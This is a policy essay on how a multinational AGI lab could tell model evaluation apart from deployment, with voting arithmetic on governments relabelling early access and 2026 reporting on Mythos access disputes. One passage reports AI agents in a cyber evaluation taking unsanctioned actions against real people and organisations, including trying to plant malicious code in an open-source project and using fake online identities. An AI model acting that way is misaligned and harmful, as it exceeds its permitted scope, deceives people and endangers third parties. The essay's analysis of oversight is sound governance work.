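The result of the control test depends on the technical arrangement. Defense One points out that NSA "access" might mean using a company's service, running a version inside a government environment, or receiving a model to test the security of classified networks. When a version runs inside a government environment, the lab keeps control only if the model stops working when the lab withdraws permission.

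The table applies the tests to six cases. It assumes hosted access in all but the last.

| Case | Recipient outside the lab? | Purpose | Output acted on outside? | Can the lab end the use? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safety institute tests for biological weapons risk | Yes | To learn about the model | No, only findings about the model leave the test | Yes | Evaluation |
| A cyber agency scans its own networks | Yes | Work | Yes, the agency repairs what the model finds | Yes | Deployment |
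| An intelligence service works on foreign codes | Yes | Work | Yes, but later and in secret | Yes | Deployment |
| A finance ministry drafts a budget | Yes | Work | Yes, after officials and parliament review it | Yes | Deployment, with low risk |
| A health service advises ten million patients | Yes | Work | Yes, at once and on a large scale | Yes, but a sudden end could harm patients | Deployment |
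| A member copies the weights to a secret data centre | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | No | Deployment |

### Which test should prevail

The recipient test gives the same answer in all six cases, so it cannot distinguish a safety institute from a spy agency. It would also be easy to evade. For example, a member could avoid the vote by asking the lab's own staff to scan a foreign network and send it the results. The recipient test would not count this as deployment, because no outsider used the model, but the effect test would. Knowing the recipient still helps determine who is responsible for the use, but it should not determine whether the use is deployment.

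The effect and control tests give different answers for the cyber agency. The lab can end the use at any time, which suggests that it isn't deployment, but the agency is changing the systems that run a country's power supply. The effect test should prevail, because disconnecting the agency does not undo those changes. The same reasoning applies to the foreign codes, though nobody at the lab may ever see the effect. The service reads the messages, and months later its government takes a different position in a negotiation. Where a member keeps the results secret, the charter should presume that somebody will act on them, because otherwise the most secret uses would be the easiest to exempt.

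The safety institute's tests could also cause disagreement. Suppose the institute wants a copy of the weights because its questions about pathogens are too sensitive to send to the lab. The purpose would be evaluation, but the lab's loss of control should matter more, because the lab could not recall the copy or check what the institute later did with it. The institute could instead send its own people and questions to a secure room at the lab, or run the model on a machine that needs new permission from the lab every day. If neither is enough, the members should vote on whether to provide the copy, as Forethought's draft treaty would require for a release of weights.

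For the same reason, the secret data centre fails the control test as soon as the copy arrives, even if nobody has run the model there. The member might promise that the copy is only a backup, but the others could not verify that. By the time they learned that the copy was in use, a vote would come too late.

All four tests give the same result for the finance ministry and the health service, though their risks are very different. Officials will read and correct the draft budget before submitting it to parliament, but a wrong answer about a drug dose may reach thousands of patients before anyone notices. The tests distinguish deployment from evaluation but do not rank deployments by risk. A charter would need a lighter approval process for uses like the finance ministry's than for uses like the health service's, or the board would be burdened with trivial votes.

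A director who has to decide quickly could first ask whether the lab would lose control of the model, because if it would, the use counts as deployment. The director could then ask whether anyone will act on the output. The purpose of the use decides the question only if the lab keeps control and no output leaves the test.

### What government testers receive

Testing is the hardest use to separate from deployment, because good testing requires much of what an operational agency would want. Existing practice offers no settled rule to copy. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes current access standards as fragmented, with AI labs setting them ad hoc for different users.

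In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with three companies in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across government may take part.

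Each of these terms makes sense for testing. A model that refuses every question about pathogens would reveal little about biological weapons risk, and the officials who can recognise a dangerous answer may work for an intelligence or defence agency. But an offensive hacking team would also ask for a model that doesn't refuse, a classified network and its own staff to operate the model. An outsider who saw only the terms of access could not tell whether the agency was testing the model or using it for hacking.

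British testers have had similarly deep access. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received systems at several stages of development, non-public configurations and internal security information, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. They also worked with early safeguards and data from classifiers, the programs that screen a model's requests and answers. Anthropic changed its defences in response to their findings, as evaluation access is meant to allow.

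The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran closed tests on Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a specially prepared target, and simulated multi-step attacks. A successful attack in such a test shows how skilled the model is without exposing anyone's real network. AISI later received and tested a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development.

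It is less clear how long testers keep a model. NIST set no time limit when it announced the CAISI agreements, which cover assessment before and after release. Executive Order 14409 lets developers give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners, but it does not require the government to stop using the model when the 30 days end. The detailed framework might require this, but the administration had not published it by 13 October 2026, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). It is also unclear whether the framework would let developers share models with foreign governments, which would matter to a joint lab that hired an American company.

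All of this access is voluntary, and a tester can lose it from one version to the next. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI for testing, although similar US organisations had received it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. In a joint lab, a right to test before the vote would avoid this problem. It would also make the boundary between testing and operational use more important, because the lab could no longer refuse a tester it did not trust.

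### Who sees the results

AISI publishes some of its findings. The Record reports that the British government, in a letter to businesses, cited AISI's judgment that Mythos was better at cyber offence than any model AISI had assessed before. AISI also shares work with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on how defenders can use frontier AI. None of this turns the evaluation into deployment, because AISI is passing on knowledge about the model. It would be different if AISI sent the NCSC a list of flaws that Mythos had found in a particular company's network.

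American test results have become harder to see. In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) published a letter to the White House about these reports. Some related work has stayed public. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October the company Scale published DualChem, a test of models' risks in chemistry, through a partnership with the agency, which by then was apparently calling itself CAISSI. Governments can therefore share a testing method without sharing the results for any one model.

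The executive order goes further and puts much of the work inside the NSA. The agency helps build a classified process for measuring models' cyber skills, and its director decides which models count as "covered". Developers learn of the assessments only "as appropriate". In Breaking Defense (2026), Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute objects that a developer can neither see nor contest the benchmark behind this label. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the same official sets the standard and judges who meets it, with no outside check. The NSA also wants to use the models for its own work, so it may be slow to report abilities it values.

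A joint lab could not let one member keep its test findings to itself, because the main reason for letting testers in before the vote is to inform the vote. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo) identifies two obstacles to sharing. Companies may be less willing to allow tests if the results are shared, and governments may withhold findings that touch on national security. The first obstacle is smaller when governments own the lab, but the second remains. As a compromise, the tester could tell all members what it found the model can do and how confident it is in those findings, while withholding the exact questions and methods.

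### When testing has become use

The NSA's use of Mythos is the best real example of the problem. Officials told the New York Times that the agency had permission to use the model on an "experimental" basis, even though the Pentagon had banned Anthropic's products. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the agency was testing the defences of US military networks and looking for weaknesses in networks in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The accounts come mostly from unnamed officials and do not establish how far the agency went into any foreign network. Even so, they show why calling a use "experimental" cannot settle whether the model has been deployed.

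The clearest sign of operational use is an attack on a live target. An agency can find out whether Mythos could break into a well-defended foreign network by building a replica and attacking that. If it breaks into the real network, it learns something about the model but also gains access to the network. Some officials gave operational reasons for keeping Mythos. Senior NSA officials argued that finding and patching flaws in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without it, and a recently departed official said that giving it up would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". That description suggests operational use, because losing a test might leave a government less informed but would not disarm it.

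A defender of live testing could reply that replicas never fully match real systems. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how well results from test settings carry over to the real world. If the members need to know how a model performs on a working power grid, they may have to test it on one. They can then approve the trial as a small deployment, with a named target and an end date. Calling it an evaluation would let it go ahead without a vote, just when mistakes could start to affect people outside the test.

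Testers can also reach live targets by accident. During a cyber evaluation by AISI, Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, Out-Law reports. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press for its approval. AISI knew of no real-world harm but treated it as a serious security incident. The accident did not make the institute an operational user, but the exemption for evaluation assumes a closed setting, and this one was not fully closed. In a joint lab, such a test should stop until the institute has secured the test environment and told the members what happened.

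Another sign of deployment is that results go to operational units. A testing body can also give other agencies access to a model. Axios reported that the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos through AISI. They may have been helping to evaluate it, much as officials from several agencies help CAISI, and Axios does not describe what they did with it. But if a joint lab gave a safety institute access for evaluation and a spy agency logged in through the same account, the lab would record the agency's use as evaluation, whatever the agency was doing. The lab should therefore know which body each user works for and where the output goes. As an exception, a tester who happens to find a serious flaw in widely used software should be able to tell the company that makes it, so that it can be fixed.

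A missing end date is weaker evidence. A test normally ends when the tester has answered its question, while operational work continues because new targets and tasks keep arriving. But developers also update their models, so a safety institute may have good reason to keep testing for years, as the CAISI agreements allow. Each round of testing should therefore have its own question and closing date. A new checkpoint can start a new round, but an agency that keeps asking for extensions without a new question is probably using the model for something other than testing.

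The last sign of deployment is that the lab gets no report. Members accept the risk of early access because the tester helps them understand the model. Without a report, they learn nothing in return for that risk, and the tester looks like any other user. A classified test may need a short report with the sensitive parts removed, but merely confirming that the test took place would not be enough. How the lab could check such a report is a separate oversight problem.

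Some of these signs matter more than others. Deliberately attacking a live target, or giving the model's output to a unit that will act on it, should be enough for the use to count as deployment. A missing date or report is better treated as a breach of the terms, and the lab can suspend access until the tester corrects it.

In the grid case, the cyber agency could begin the next morning without a vote if it ran the model for two weeks against a copy of the grid's control software and reported to the lab what the model could do. It would need the members' approval to use the model on the working grid, or to start repairing the real system using flaws found in the copy. Even urgent, welcome repairs would need approval, though the members might give it within the hour.

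## Why would a member want its early access called something else?

If testing needs no vote but operational use does, a government has a reason to describe its agency's operational work as testing or as the lab's internal use. *Relabelling* means giving an activity a name that puts it under a lighter rule, without changing the activity. The cyber agency in the opening case would be relabelling if it repaired the live grid and recorded the repairs as an evaluation.

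Besides saving time, a name that avoids a vote helps keep the work secret. Requesting a vote reveals to the other governments what an agency wants to do, and perhaps which of its own networks is weak. Avoiding the vote also lets the agency escape any conditions the members might attach and any later halt to deployment. How much a member gains depends on the voting rules, and only MacAskill's design has rules precise enough to calculate the gain.

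### How the name changes the vote

In Forethought's note, votes are allocated by equity. The United States holds 52 per cent of the equity and the eight other founders hold 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent goes to countries "in good standing", which have agreed not to train frontier models on their own. The remaining 23 per cent is for sale in stages to countries, companies and individuals, though only countries can vote.

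The draft leaves some details open, so the arithmetic is based on the assumptions that countries end up owning all the equity, every country votes its full share, and the eight smaller founders split their 15 per cent evenly, at just under 1.9 per cent each.

If giving an agency access counts as an ordinary decision, it needs only a simple majority, and the United States can approve it alone. If it counts as deployment, it needs two thirds of the votes, and the United States is 14.7 percentage points short. Two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, must also agree, so at least five others must join the United States. Those five would bring its side to only 61.4 per cent, so it would still need 5.3 points from other countries. Without votes from non-founders, it would need all eight other founders, for a total of 67 per cent, and any one of them could block the deployment.

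These figures change if companies buy in, because their shares carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, only 77 points of equity would vote, and the United States' 52 points would give it 67.5 per cent of the votes. It would then pass the two-thirds threshold alone, and only the founders' condition would restrain it. The draft treaty leaves that condition out, so under the treaty the United States could deploy a model without anyone's agreement. It would need help again if other countries bought more than one of the 23 points. If unsold shares also carry no votes, the United States would have 67.5 per cent of the votes on the first day.

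The 10 per cent for countries in good standing is also uncertain. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members but not for cooperative non-members, so these countries may own shares they cannot vote.

| Who votes | US share of the votes | Further equity the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Countries own and vote all the equity | 52.0% | 14.7 points |
| Companies own half of the 23 points for sale | 58.8% | 7.0 points |
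| Companies own all 23 points | 67.5% | None |
| Companies own all 23 points, and countries in good standing have no vote | 77.6% | None |

In every row, the United States can make ordinary decisions alone, but under the body of the note it needs the agreement of five other founders for a deployment.

A smaller founder also gains if early access is called an ordinary decision rather than deployment. Suppose the Dutch cyber agency wants the model. The Netherlands needs American support either way, because all the other countries together have at most 48 per cent. That support is enough for an ordinary decision, but for deployment the Netherlands has to persuade at least four more founders. A founder that hopes to get access through a deal with the United States alone has a reason not to object when American agencies get access through an ordinary decision.

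Five of the nine founders belong to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Forethought chose them partly because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. But the founders' condition requires six founders to approve a deployment, so the alliance could not approve a secret use as deployment without bringing in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Germany.

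Relabelling might not require concealment. The draft treaty provides for an expert committee to decide, if necessary, when a system has become AGI, but it names nobody to decide when a model has been deployed. Interpreting "deployed" is not on the list of major decisions, so on a plain reading a simple majority would settle it, and the United States has one. It could vote openly that use by member agencies is not deployment. The other founders could reply that this amounts to amending the treaty, which takes two thirds, but the draft provides no way to settle that dispute.

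The American majority is deliberate. In a footnote to *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026), a second posting of the same note, MacAskill concedes that the arrangement underrepresents most of the world's population but says he assumes the United States would not accept less influence.

### When relabelling pays

A member that asks for a vote gets the model later. One that relabels gets it now and risks getting caught. In the simplest model, relabelling pays if

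*months gained × value of a month > chance of detection × penalty*

This assumes that the vote would eventually succeed, that the government cares only about average gains and losses, and that it can express both in money. "Detection" also has to mean that the other members have enough evidence to show that an agency's work was operational, not just that it has an account. A vague charter makes this harder to show and lets a member that is caught claim an honest misunderstanding, which probably reduces the penalty.

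The numbers in this example are invented. A member values a month of early use at €40 million, and relabelling brings the model forward by three months, for a gain of €120 million. If the other members catch it, it loses access for a year, which at the same monthly value costs €480 million. Relabelling is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below 25 per cent, the point at which the expected penalty equals the gain. At 20 per cent, the expected penalty is €96 million, while at 30 per cent it is €144 million and the member does better to wait.

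That figure is the three months gained divided by the twelve months lost. When the penalty is a suspension, a more powerful model raises the gain and the penalty together, so the figure stays the same. In practice, the months gained and the months lost are unlikely to be worth the same. An agency gets the most from a model while few others have it and the flaws it finds are still unrepaired, so a suspension that starts a year later may deter less than its length suggests.

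The incentive to relabel depends heavily on how long the agency must wait for a vote. If the members could vote within a week, relabelling would gain the agency only about €10 million, and a 2 per cent chance of detection would be roughly enough to deter it.

Suspecting that another member has already relabelled its early access can lead a member to do the same. Suppose the member that faced a 30 per cent chance of detection and decided to wait now believes there is an even chance that another has started. If it is right, waiting leaves it behind a rival agency and costs it a further €80 million, which early use would avoid. The penalty would probably be lower as well, because governments that have broken a rule themselves will hesitate to punish others for it. Suppose it would halve to €240 million in that case. Averaged over both possibilities, the gain from relabelling is now €160 million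 and the expected penalty €108 million, so the member relabels.

With these figures, a member would switch from waiting to relabelling once it put the chance of another member cheating above about 16 per cent. This could happen even if nobody had cheated. If the members trust each other, they all wait, and their trust is justified. But under the same rules, the same members could start to suspect each other and relabel for protection, which would give the others good reason to be suspicious.

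A government is seldom the single decision-maker that the model assumes. The cyber agency gets the months of early use, while the foreign ministry must deal with angry partners and the treasury may have paid for a share in a lab that then suspends the country. An agency that chooses what to call its early access may relabel it even when the country as a whole would lose.

### Which governments sought restricted models in 2026

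Anthropic's Mythos models are the best evidence so far of how much governments want a model that the public cannot use. While Mythos Preview was limited to selected organisations, the company worked with the US government on "testing and deploying" the model inside national security and other sensitive departments, according to the news report *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*. According to the same report, the United Kingdom was the only foreign government known to have access, through its testing institute, AISI.

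American agencies wanted Mythos for their own work, and by June their technology leaders were complaining that the White House had not told them how to obtain it and use it on their networks (Kelley and DiMolfetta, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*, 2026). According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, an earlier version of Executive Order 14409 would have given the government a preview of 90 days instead of 30, and the White House postponed the signing over worries about American competitiveness. If a government kept a model for its own use during the preview, the shorter period would have cut the months gained in the simple model from three to one.

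In April the British government was seeking more than testing, and was negotiating supervised early access through AISI for British companies, especially in finance, according to Crowdfund Insider's *UK Government in Discussions with Anthropic for Limited Access to Claude Mythos* (2026). The article does not report the outcome.

Continental Europe got much less access. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Germany's federal cybersecurity office, the BSI, was talking to Anthropic and had learned something about how Mythos worked, but could not test the model itself. Gizmodo's *European cyber agencies feel left out of Anthropic's spooky AI party* describes a Politico survey of eight continental agencies. A spokesman for the Dutch agency told Politico that without technical details it was hard to verify how serious the flaws found by the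 model were. So an agency without access could not judge how much it was missing, and in the simple model that kind of ignorance feeds suspicion.

In May, the EU still had no access to Mythos, although OpenAI was widening European access to its own models (Schaefer, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, 2026). Brussels had been negotiating for access, an AFP report confirms (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026).

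Part of that delay came from Washington. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the ban covered cyber defenders in partner countries and foreign employees of American companies. Anthropic cut off every customer a day later. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", as Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reports. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for digital policy, called Europe a reliable partner and no security risk, according to News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026).

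Americans got the model back first. On 26 June, the US government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). The government lifted the remaining restrictions a few days later.

British access was less secure than it had looked in the spring. Anthropic left AISI out of its pre-release tests for the first time with Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says this may have been an isolated decision, since AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days before.

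These governments were dealing with a private company under American jurisdiction, and none had a vote. The events show that governments want such models early and notice when others get them first. But the events can't show how the same governments would behave as co-owners, because a member of a joint lab would have agreed to wait and could help decide how long.

### Who knew first that some encryption was weak

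Governments can also compete for what a model has discovered, as became clear in December 2026. On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use, according to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026). The agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". They did not name the companies or the algorithms (YAC News, *NSA tells national security system operators to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately*, 2026).

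VandeHei reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking privately to the US administration since the summer. They told the NSA and CAISI, the American testing centre, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Even if the talks began only in the last days of summer, American officials had about ten weeks' notice before the public warning.

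The NSA had also spent months using AI itself to check encryption standards and was keeping the results secret, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause*, which cites the New York Times.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, its chief technology officer told journalists (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He called the discovery new and valid but said questions about who made it should go to the NSA. Martin does not report when Britain was told, or whether the Americans told anyone else. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, had also been briefed before the announcement, its chief executive said afterwards.

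On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had independently found cryptographic weaknesses. Unreleased models found them, and the companies will not publish their methods, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

None of these reports shows that the NSA used the discoveries to read anyone's messages. But ten weeks' notice is very useful to a code-breaking agency, which can start protecting its own government's systems, decide what to tell its allies, and investigate whether the weakness works against an adversary. YAC News quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries already store encrypted data to decrypt it later. A new weakness can therefore expose messages sent years ago.

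At a joint lab, the same thing could happen without any agency logging in. The lab's staff might find a weakness while using the model internally, and one of them might tell a member's officials. The member would then have the most valuable part of early access, while the lab's records would show only internal use. The effect test would catch this once a code-breaking service acted on the result, but only if the other members found out.

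A US proposal would make such a channel official. Reuters reported on 7 December, in a story The Jerusalem Post ran as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, that the NSA is considering requiring a first look at any significant findings from AI code-breaking research. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the agency's request. Reuters could not determine whether the proposal would become a formal rule. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "who sees what when" was rightly the government's decision.

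His remark assumes there is only one government. Forethought suggests that an international project might hire Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind to build its models. If a first-look rule applied to such a contractor, the NSA might see a discovery before the lab's other owners did. The United States wouldn't have to relabel its early access, since its contractor would be obeying American law.

### Is there evidence of relabelling?

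Governments' demand for early access is well documented. Relabelling is harder to establish, because it requires showing that a stricter rule applied, that the activity stayed the same, and that a government chose another name to avoid the rule. None of the 2026 events described here clearly meets all three conditions.

The NSA's "experimental" use of Mythos is the closest example, because calling it that helped the agency avoid the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic's products. But evidence of the motive is missing, and officials may have believed they were running an experiment. No partner was misled either, since the permission came from the officials' own government.

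Britain's plan to give banks early access through AISI would have run operational use through a testing body. The negotiators did not hide this, and Crowdfund Insider's article describes the arrangement as a "restricted deployment". But a joint lab could easily use one channel for both testing and operational work in the same way, and its logs might then list a bank's work under the institute's name.

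The American review of new models is a different parallel, because it concerns control over models rather than their use. Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* notes that the order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing. But VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and he compares the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime. RUSI had warned in the summer that a government can also command what companies offer voluntarily. If VandeHei is right, the administration has been doing something close to licensing under a milder name. However, he could not establish why it keeps the practice quiet, and companies may have agreed to hold back models that worried them too.

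This lack of clear cases is weak evidence about how members of a joint lab would behave. In 2026 no government needed its partners' votes before using a model, so none had a reason to avoid such a vote. Outsiders would also struggle to detect a successful relabelling. The most convincing evidence would be records showing that an agency learned its work needed approval, changed the description, and carried on with the same users and targets.

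### What could hold a member back

Members of a joint lab would deal with each other for years. If a government is caught relabelling once, the others may delay its next request, leave its staff out of meetings or refuse to share their findings. In the invented example, the penalty was a year without access. If the members instead expelled the government for five years, it would lose €2.4 billion at the same monthly value, and a 5 per cent chance of detection would be enough to make the expected loss larger than the gain from relabelling.

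Partners do seem to react when a government abuses its position. After the June ban, RUSI described a stronger push for "AI sovereignty" in Europe. A group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans for a fully British frontier model, and the European Commission had proposed a package to build up European technology. RUSI expects poorer countries to turn to open-weight models, many of them Chinese. An American government that wants allies to depend on American AI could lose some of that dependence.

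But the ban doesn't clearly show that such losses restrain anyone. The administration reversed it within three weeks, perhaps more because of pressure at home than because of allied complaints. American customers had also lost the models, and they got Mythos 5 back before the allies did.

A founder that left a joint lab would also lose its own access to the models and might need years to build a replacement, while the member it wanted to punish had gained its advantage in months. So a threat to leave is credible mainly from founders that have something else to withhold. Forethought's note suggests that countries in the chip supply chain could bring the United States into the project by threatening not to sell it chips or the machines that make them. The same threat could also help keep the United States honest. The Netherlands, with under 2 per cent of the votes, could do far more damage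 by holding back lithography machines than by voting.

Partners may matter most to the largest member, because the draft treaty can hardly punish it. Enforcing the organisation's agreements takes two thirds of the votes, and the United States can block that by itself, which a smaller founder cannot do. In the simple model, the formal penalty for the United States is therefore close to zero, and any restraint has to come from losing trust, chips or partners. The kill switches in the data centres would add another restraint, but MacAskill himself thinks it plausible that the United States "wouldn't stand for" them.

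Sharing between allies could also reduce the temptation. The NSA told its British partner about the weak encryption, and a government that expects to learn of such things from its allies has less reason to seek a private advantage. This works better for Five Eyes members than for founders outside the alliance.

All these restraints depend on members caring about the years ahead, but the draft treaty's arrangement is only interim. Definitive terms must replace it within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. As AGI approaches, a government may come to believe that a few months' lead will decide its position for good. MacAskill warns that countries facing "total disempowerment" may not behave as they do today. Such a government would care less about losing its partners' trust, and the models it was tempted to use early would be the most dangerous the lab had built.

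## Should every member get the same access at the same time?

The founders of a joint lab might promise every member the same access at the same time, because a government has less reason to start using a model early if it expects its partners to start on the same day. The promise could mean the same model version, starting date, amount of computing power or permitted uses, and a charter can make some of these equal but not others.

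### Four meanings of equal access

Two agencies can have different versions of the lab's newest model. One version may refuse to write attack code while the other complies, or only one agency may be able to connect the model to software that scans networks. For the cyber agency in the opening case, these settings could matter more than which generation of the model it has.

Members may also get the same version on different dates. ENISA waited three months for Mythos 5, as long as the head start in the hypothetical relabelling example.

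Once access begins, computing power determines how much a member can do. An agency with ten times as many chips can check roughly ten times as much code in a day. But members with equal numbers of chips may still have different permissions. If the charter lets each member do whatever its own law allows, one intelligence service could be free to hack foreign networks while another is not. A ban on all offensive work would apply the same rule to everyone, but only members with offensive units would give anything up.

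The same access is less useful to a member with few engineers or few people cleared to do secret work. Suppose the lab gives each of nine members 1,111 chips, and one cleared analyst can direct and check the work of 20 chips (an invented figure). A member then needs 56 analysts to use all its chips. If it has only 15, it can use 300 chips and leaves 811 idle. Better models may let one analyst supervise more chips, but somebody still has to repair the flaws the model finds, and a small state may have few people who understand the software that controls its power grid.

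### The case for equality

Giving every member the same access at the same time would prevent any one of them from getting a head start. Members of a joint lab still compete for contracts, negotiate trade terms with each other and sometimes spy on each other. A member that had a model to itself for three months could use it to look for flaws in its partners' networks as well as its enemies'.

Equal access would also help members vote on whether to deploy a model. Without it, a member might be no better able to judge the model than the Dutch cyber agency was with Mythos Preview, and would have to rely on another government's account.

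For smaller states, access may be the main reason to join. In MacAskill's design, a founder with under 2 per cent of the votes has little influence over ordinary decisions, so access to the models may matter more to it than its vote. The history of the satellite system Intelsat offers some support for this. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), European allies gained mainly access to the underlying technology and a say in running the system. They had considered threatening to build a rival, but European technology was not good enough. Petropoulos and colleagues say countries are also more likely to adopt AI systems they helped develop, because their scientists and engineers bring the techniques home.

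### The case for tiers

Every additional member with access gives spies another target. If each member had an independent 2 per cent chance of a serious leak in a given year (an illustrative figure), the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.98³, or about 6 per cent, with three members and 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17 per cent, with nine. Members with weak security add more risk than the others. Hosted access would limit the damage from a leak, because a thief with a stolen login could use the model only until the lab noticed.

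Petropoulos and colleagues propose two levels of membership. Only full members would get votes and access to the upper-tier models, and they would pay substantially more. Partial members would get cloud-based products and take part in non-sensitive research. Both levels would have entry criteria, possibly including democracy, human rights and the rule of law, with stricter standards for full members. The lab could also punish a member by restricting its access to sensitive technology before resorting to expulsion.

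This scheme sets who gets which version of a model. It does not guarantee full members the same starting date, number of chips or permitted uses, so two full members could still have very different access.

Forethought's 2025 report suggests giving a small number of founders "full technological access" and letting others join later with more limited access. A small group can negotiate faster, and the United States may be unwilling to share technology that has military uses with a larger one. Export controls could also make wider sharing illegal. The report does not define full technological access. Intelsat's members had free access to its inventions and technical data, and the equivalent at a joint lab would go beyond using a model and might include its code and training methods.

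Intelsat also shows how national law can undercut such a promise. American arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information about military satellite systems. The June 2026 ban on foreign users of Mythos 5 is a more recent case. A founder might therefore have full access under the charter and suddenly lose it under the law of the country that hosts the computers.

MacAskill's later draft treaty, in Forethought's 2026 note, has no such tiers for use of the models. It gives members extra benefits, but model access is not one of them, so on paper a member such as Germany would have no more right to use a model than a cooperative country outside the project.

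Tiers are usually based on contribution and trust, which can also conflict. New Zealand belongs to the Five Eyes but would hold only a small share of the equity. Under the draft treaty, China could join later and buy some of the 23 per cent on sale. If it bought 10 percentage points, it would hold more than five times as much as a typical smaller founder. A lab that allocated access by equity would then give China more access than New Zealand, which is probably the opposite of what the United States would want. Petropoulos and colleagues avoid this by requiring full members to meet conditions on both contribution and trust, but a trustworthy state that cannot afford the higher fee would stay in the lower tier.

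It is reasonable to divide chips according to what each member pays, because chips cost money and one member's use leaves fewer for the rest. But payment is a poor way to decide who gets the most dangerous version of a model, since paying more does not make an agency more careful.

### How EuroHPC divides computing time

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking buys and runs supercomputers for the EU and participating states. Under a 2021 EU regulation, the EU's share of computing time on a high-end machine matches its share of the machine's total cost, up to 50 per cent. For a mid-range machine, the limit is 35 per cent. The host state gets the remaining time, and where several states host a machine together, they agree on how to split that time among themselves.

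States that contribute to a machine, by hosting it or belonging to its hosting group, have guaranteed time on it. Other states have none, but their researchers and companies can compete for time by applying for part of the EU's share.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2024) applied the 50 per cent ceiling to supercomputers built for AI and required dedicated access for start-ups and small companies. In slides from June 2025, EuroHPC JU (2025) limited industrial AI projects to 30 per cent of its overall share, with free use for small AI companies. If the EU had half of a machine's time, that limit would be 15 per cent of the total.

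Applicants do not all wait equally long. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* offers newcomers small amounts of time within two working days. The largest projects, which need more than 50,000 GPU hours, have to apply by one of EuroHPC JU's two cut-off dates each month. (A GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour, so 10,000 chips would use up 50,000 in five hours.)

A newer rule, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), covers the largest facilities, called AI gigafactories, which are big enough to develop and run very large models. The EU pays up to 17 per cent of the capital cost of the computing equipment, or buys time in advance up to the same value. One or more participating states must at least match that, and a consortium, usually with private partners, pays the rest. The EU and the states get access time in proportion to what they paid.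 If the EU paid 17 per cent of that cost for a site with 10,000 chips, and the states together paid another 17 per cent, each side would get the equivalent of 1,700 chips, leaving 6,600 for the consortium.

Some of EuroHPC's decisions about access are not tied to money. The conditions for using the EU's computing time at gigafactories need the support of the EU and of at least 55 per cent of the participating EU countries, representing at least 65 per cent of those countries' combined population. Participating states outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom, have no vote on those conditions, even though users there can be eligible for the time.

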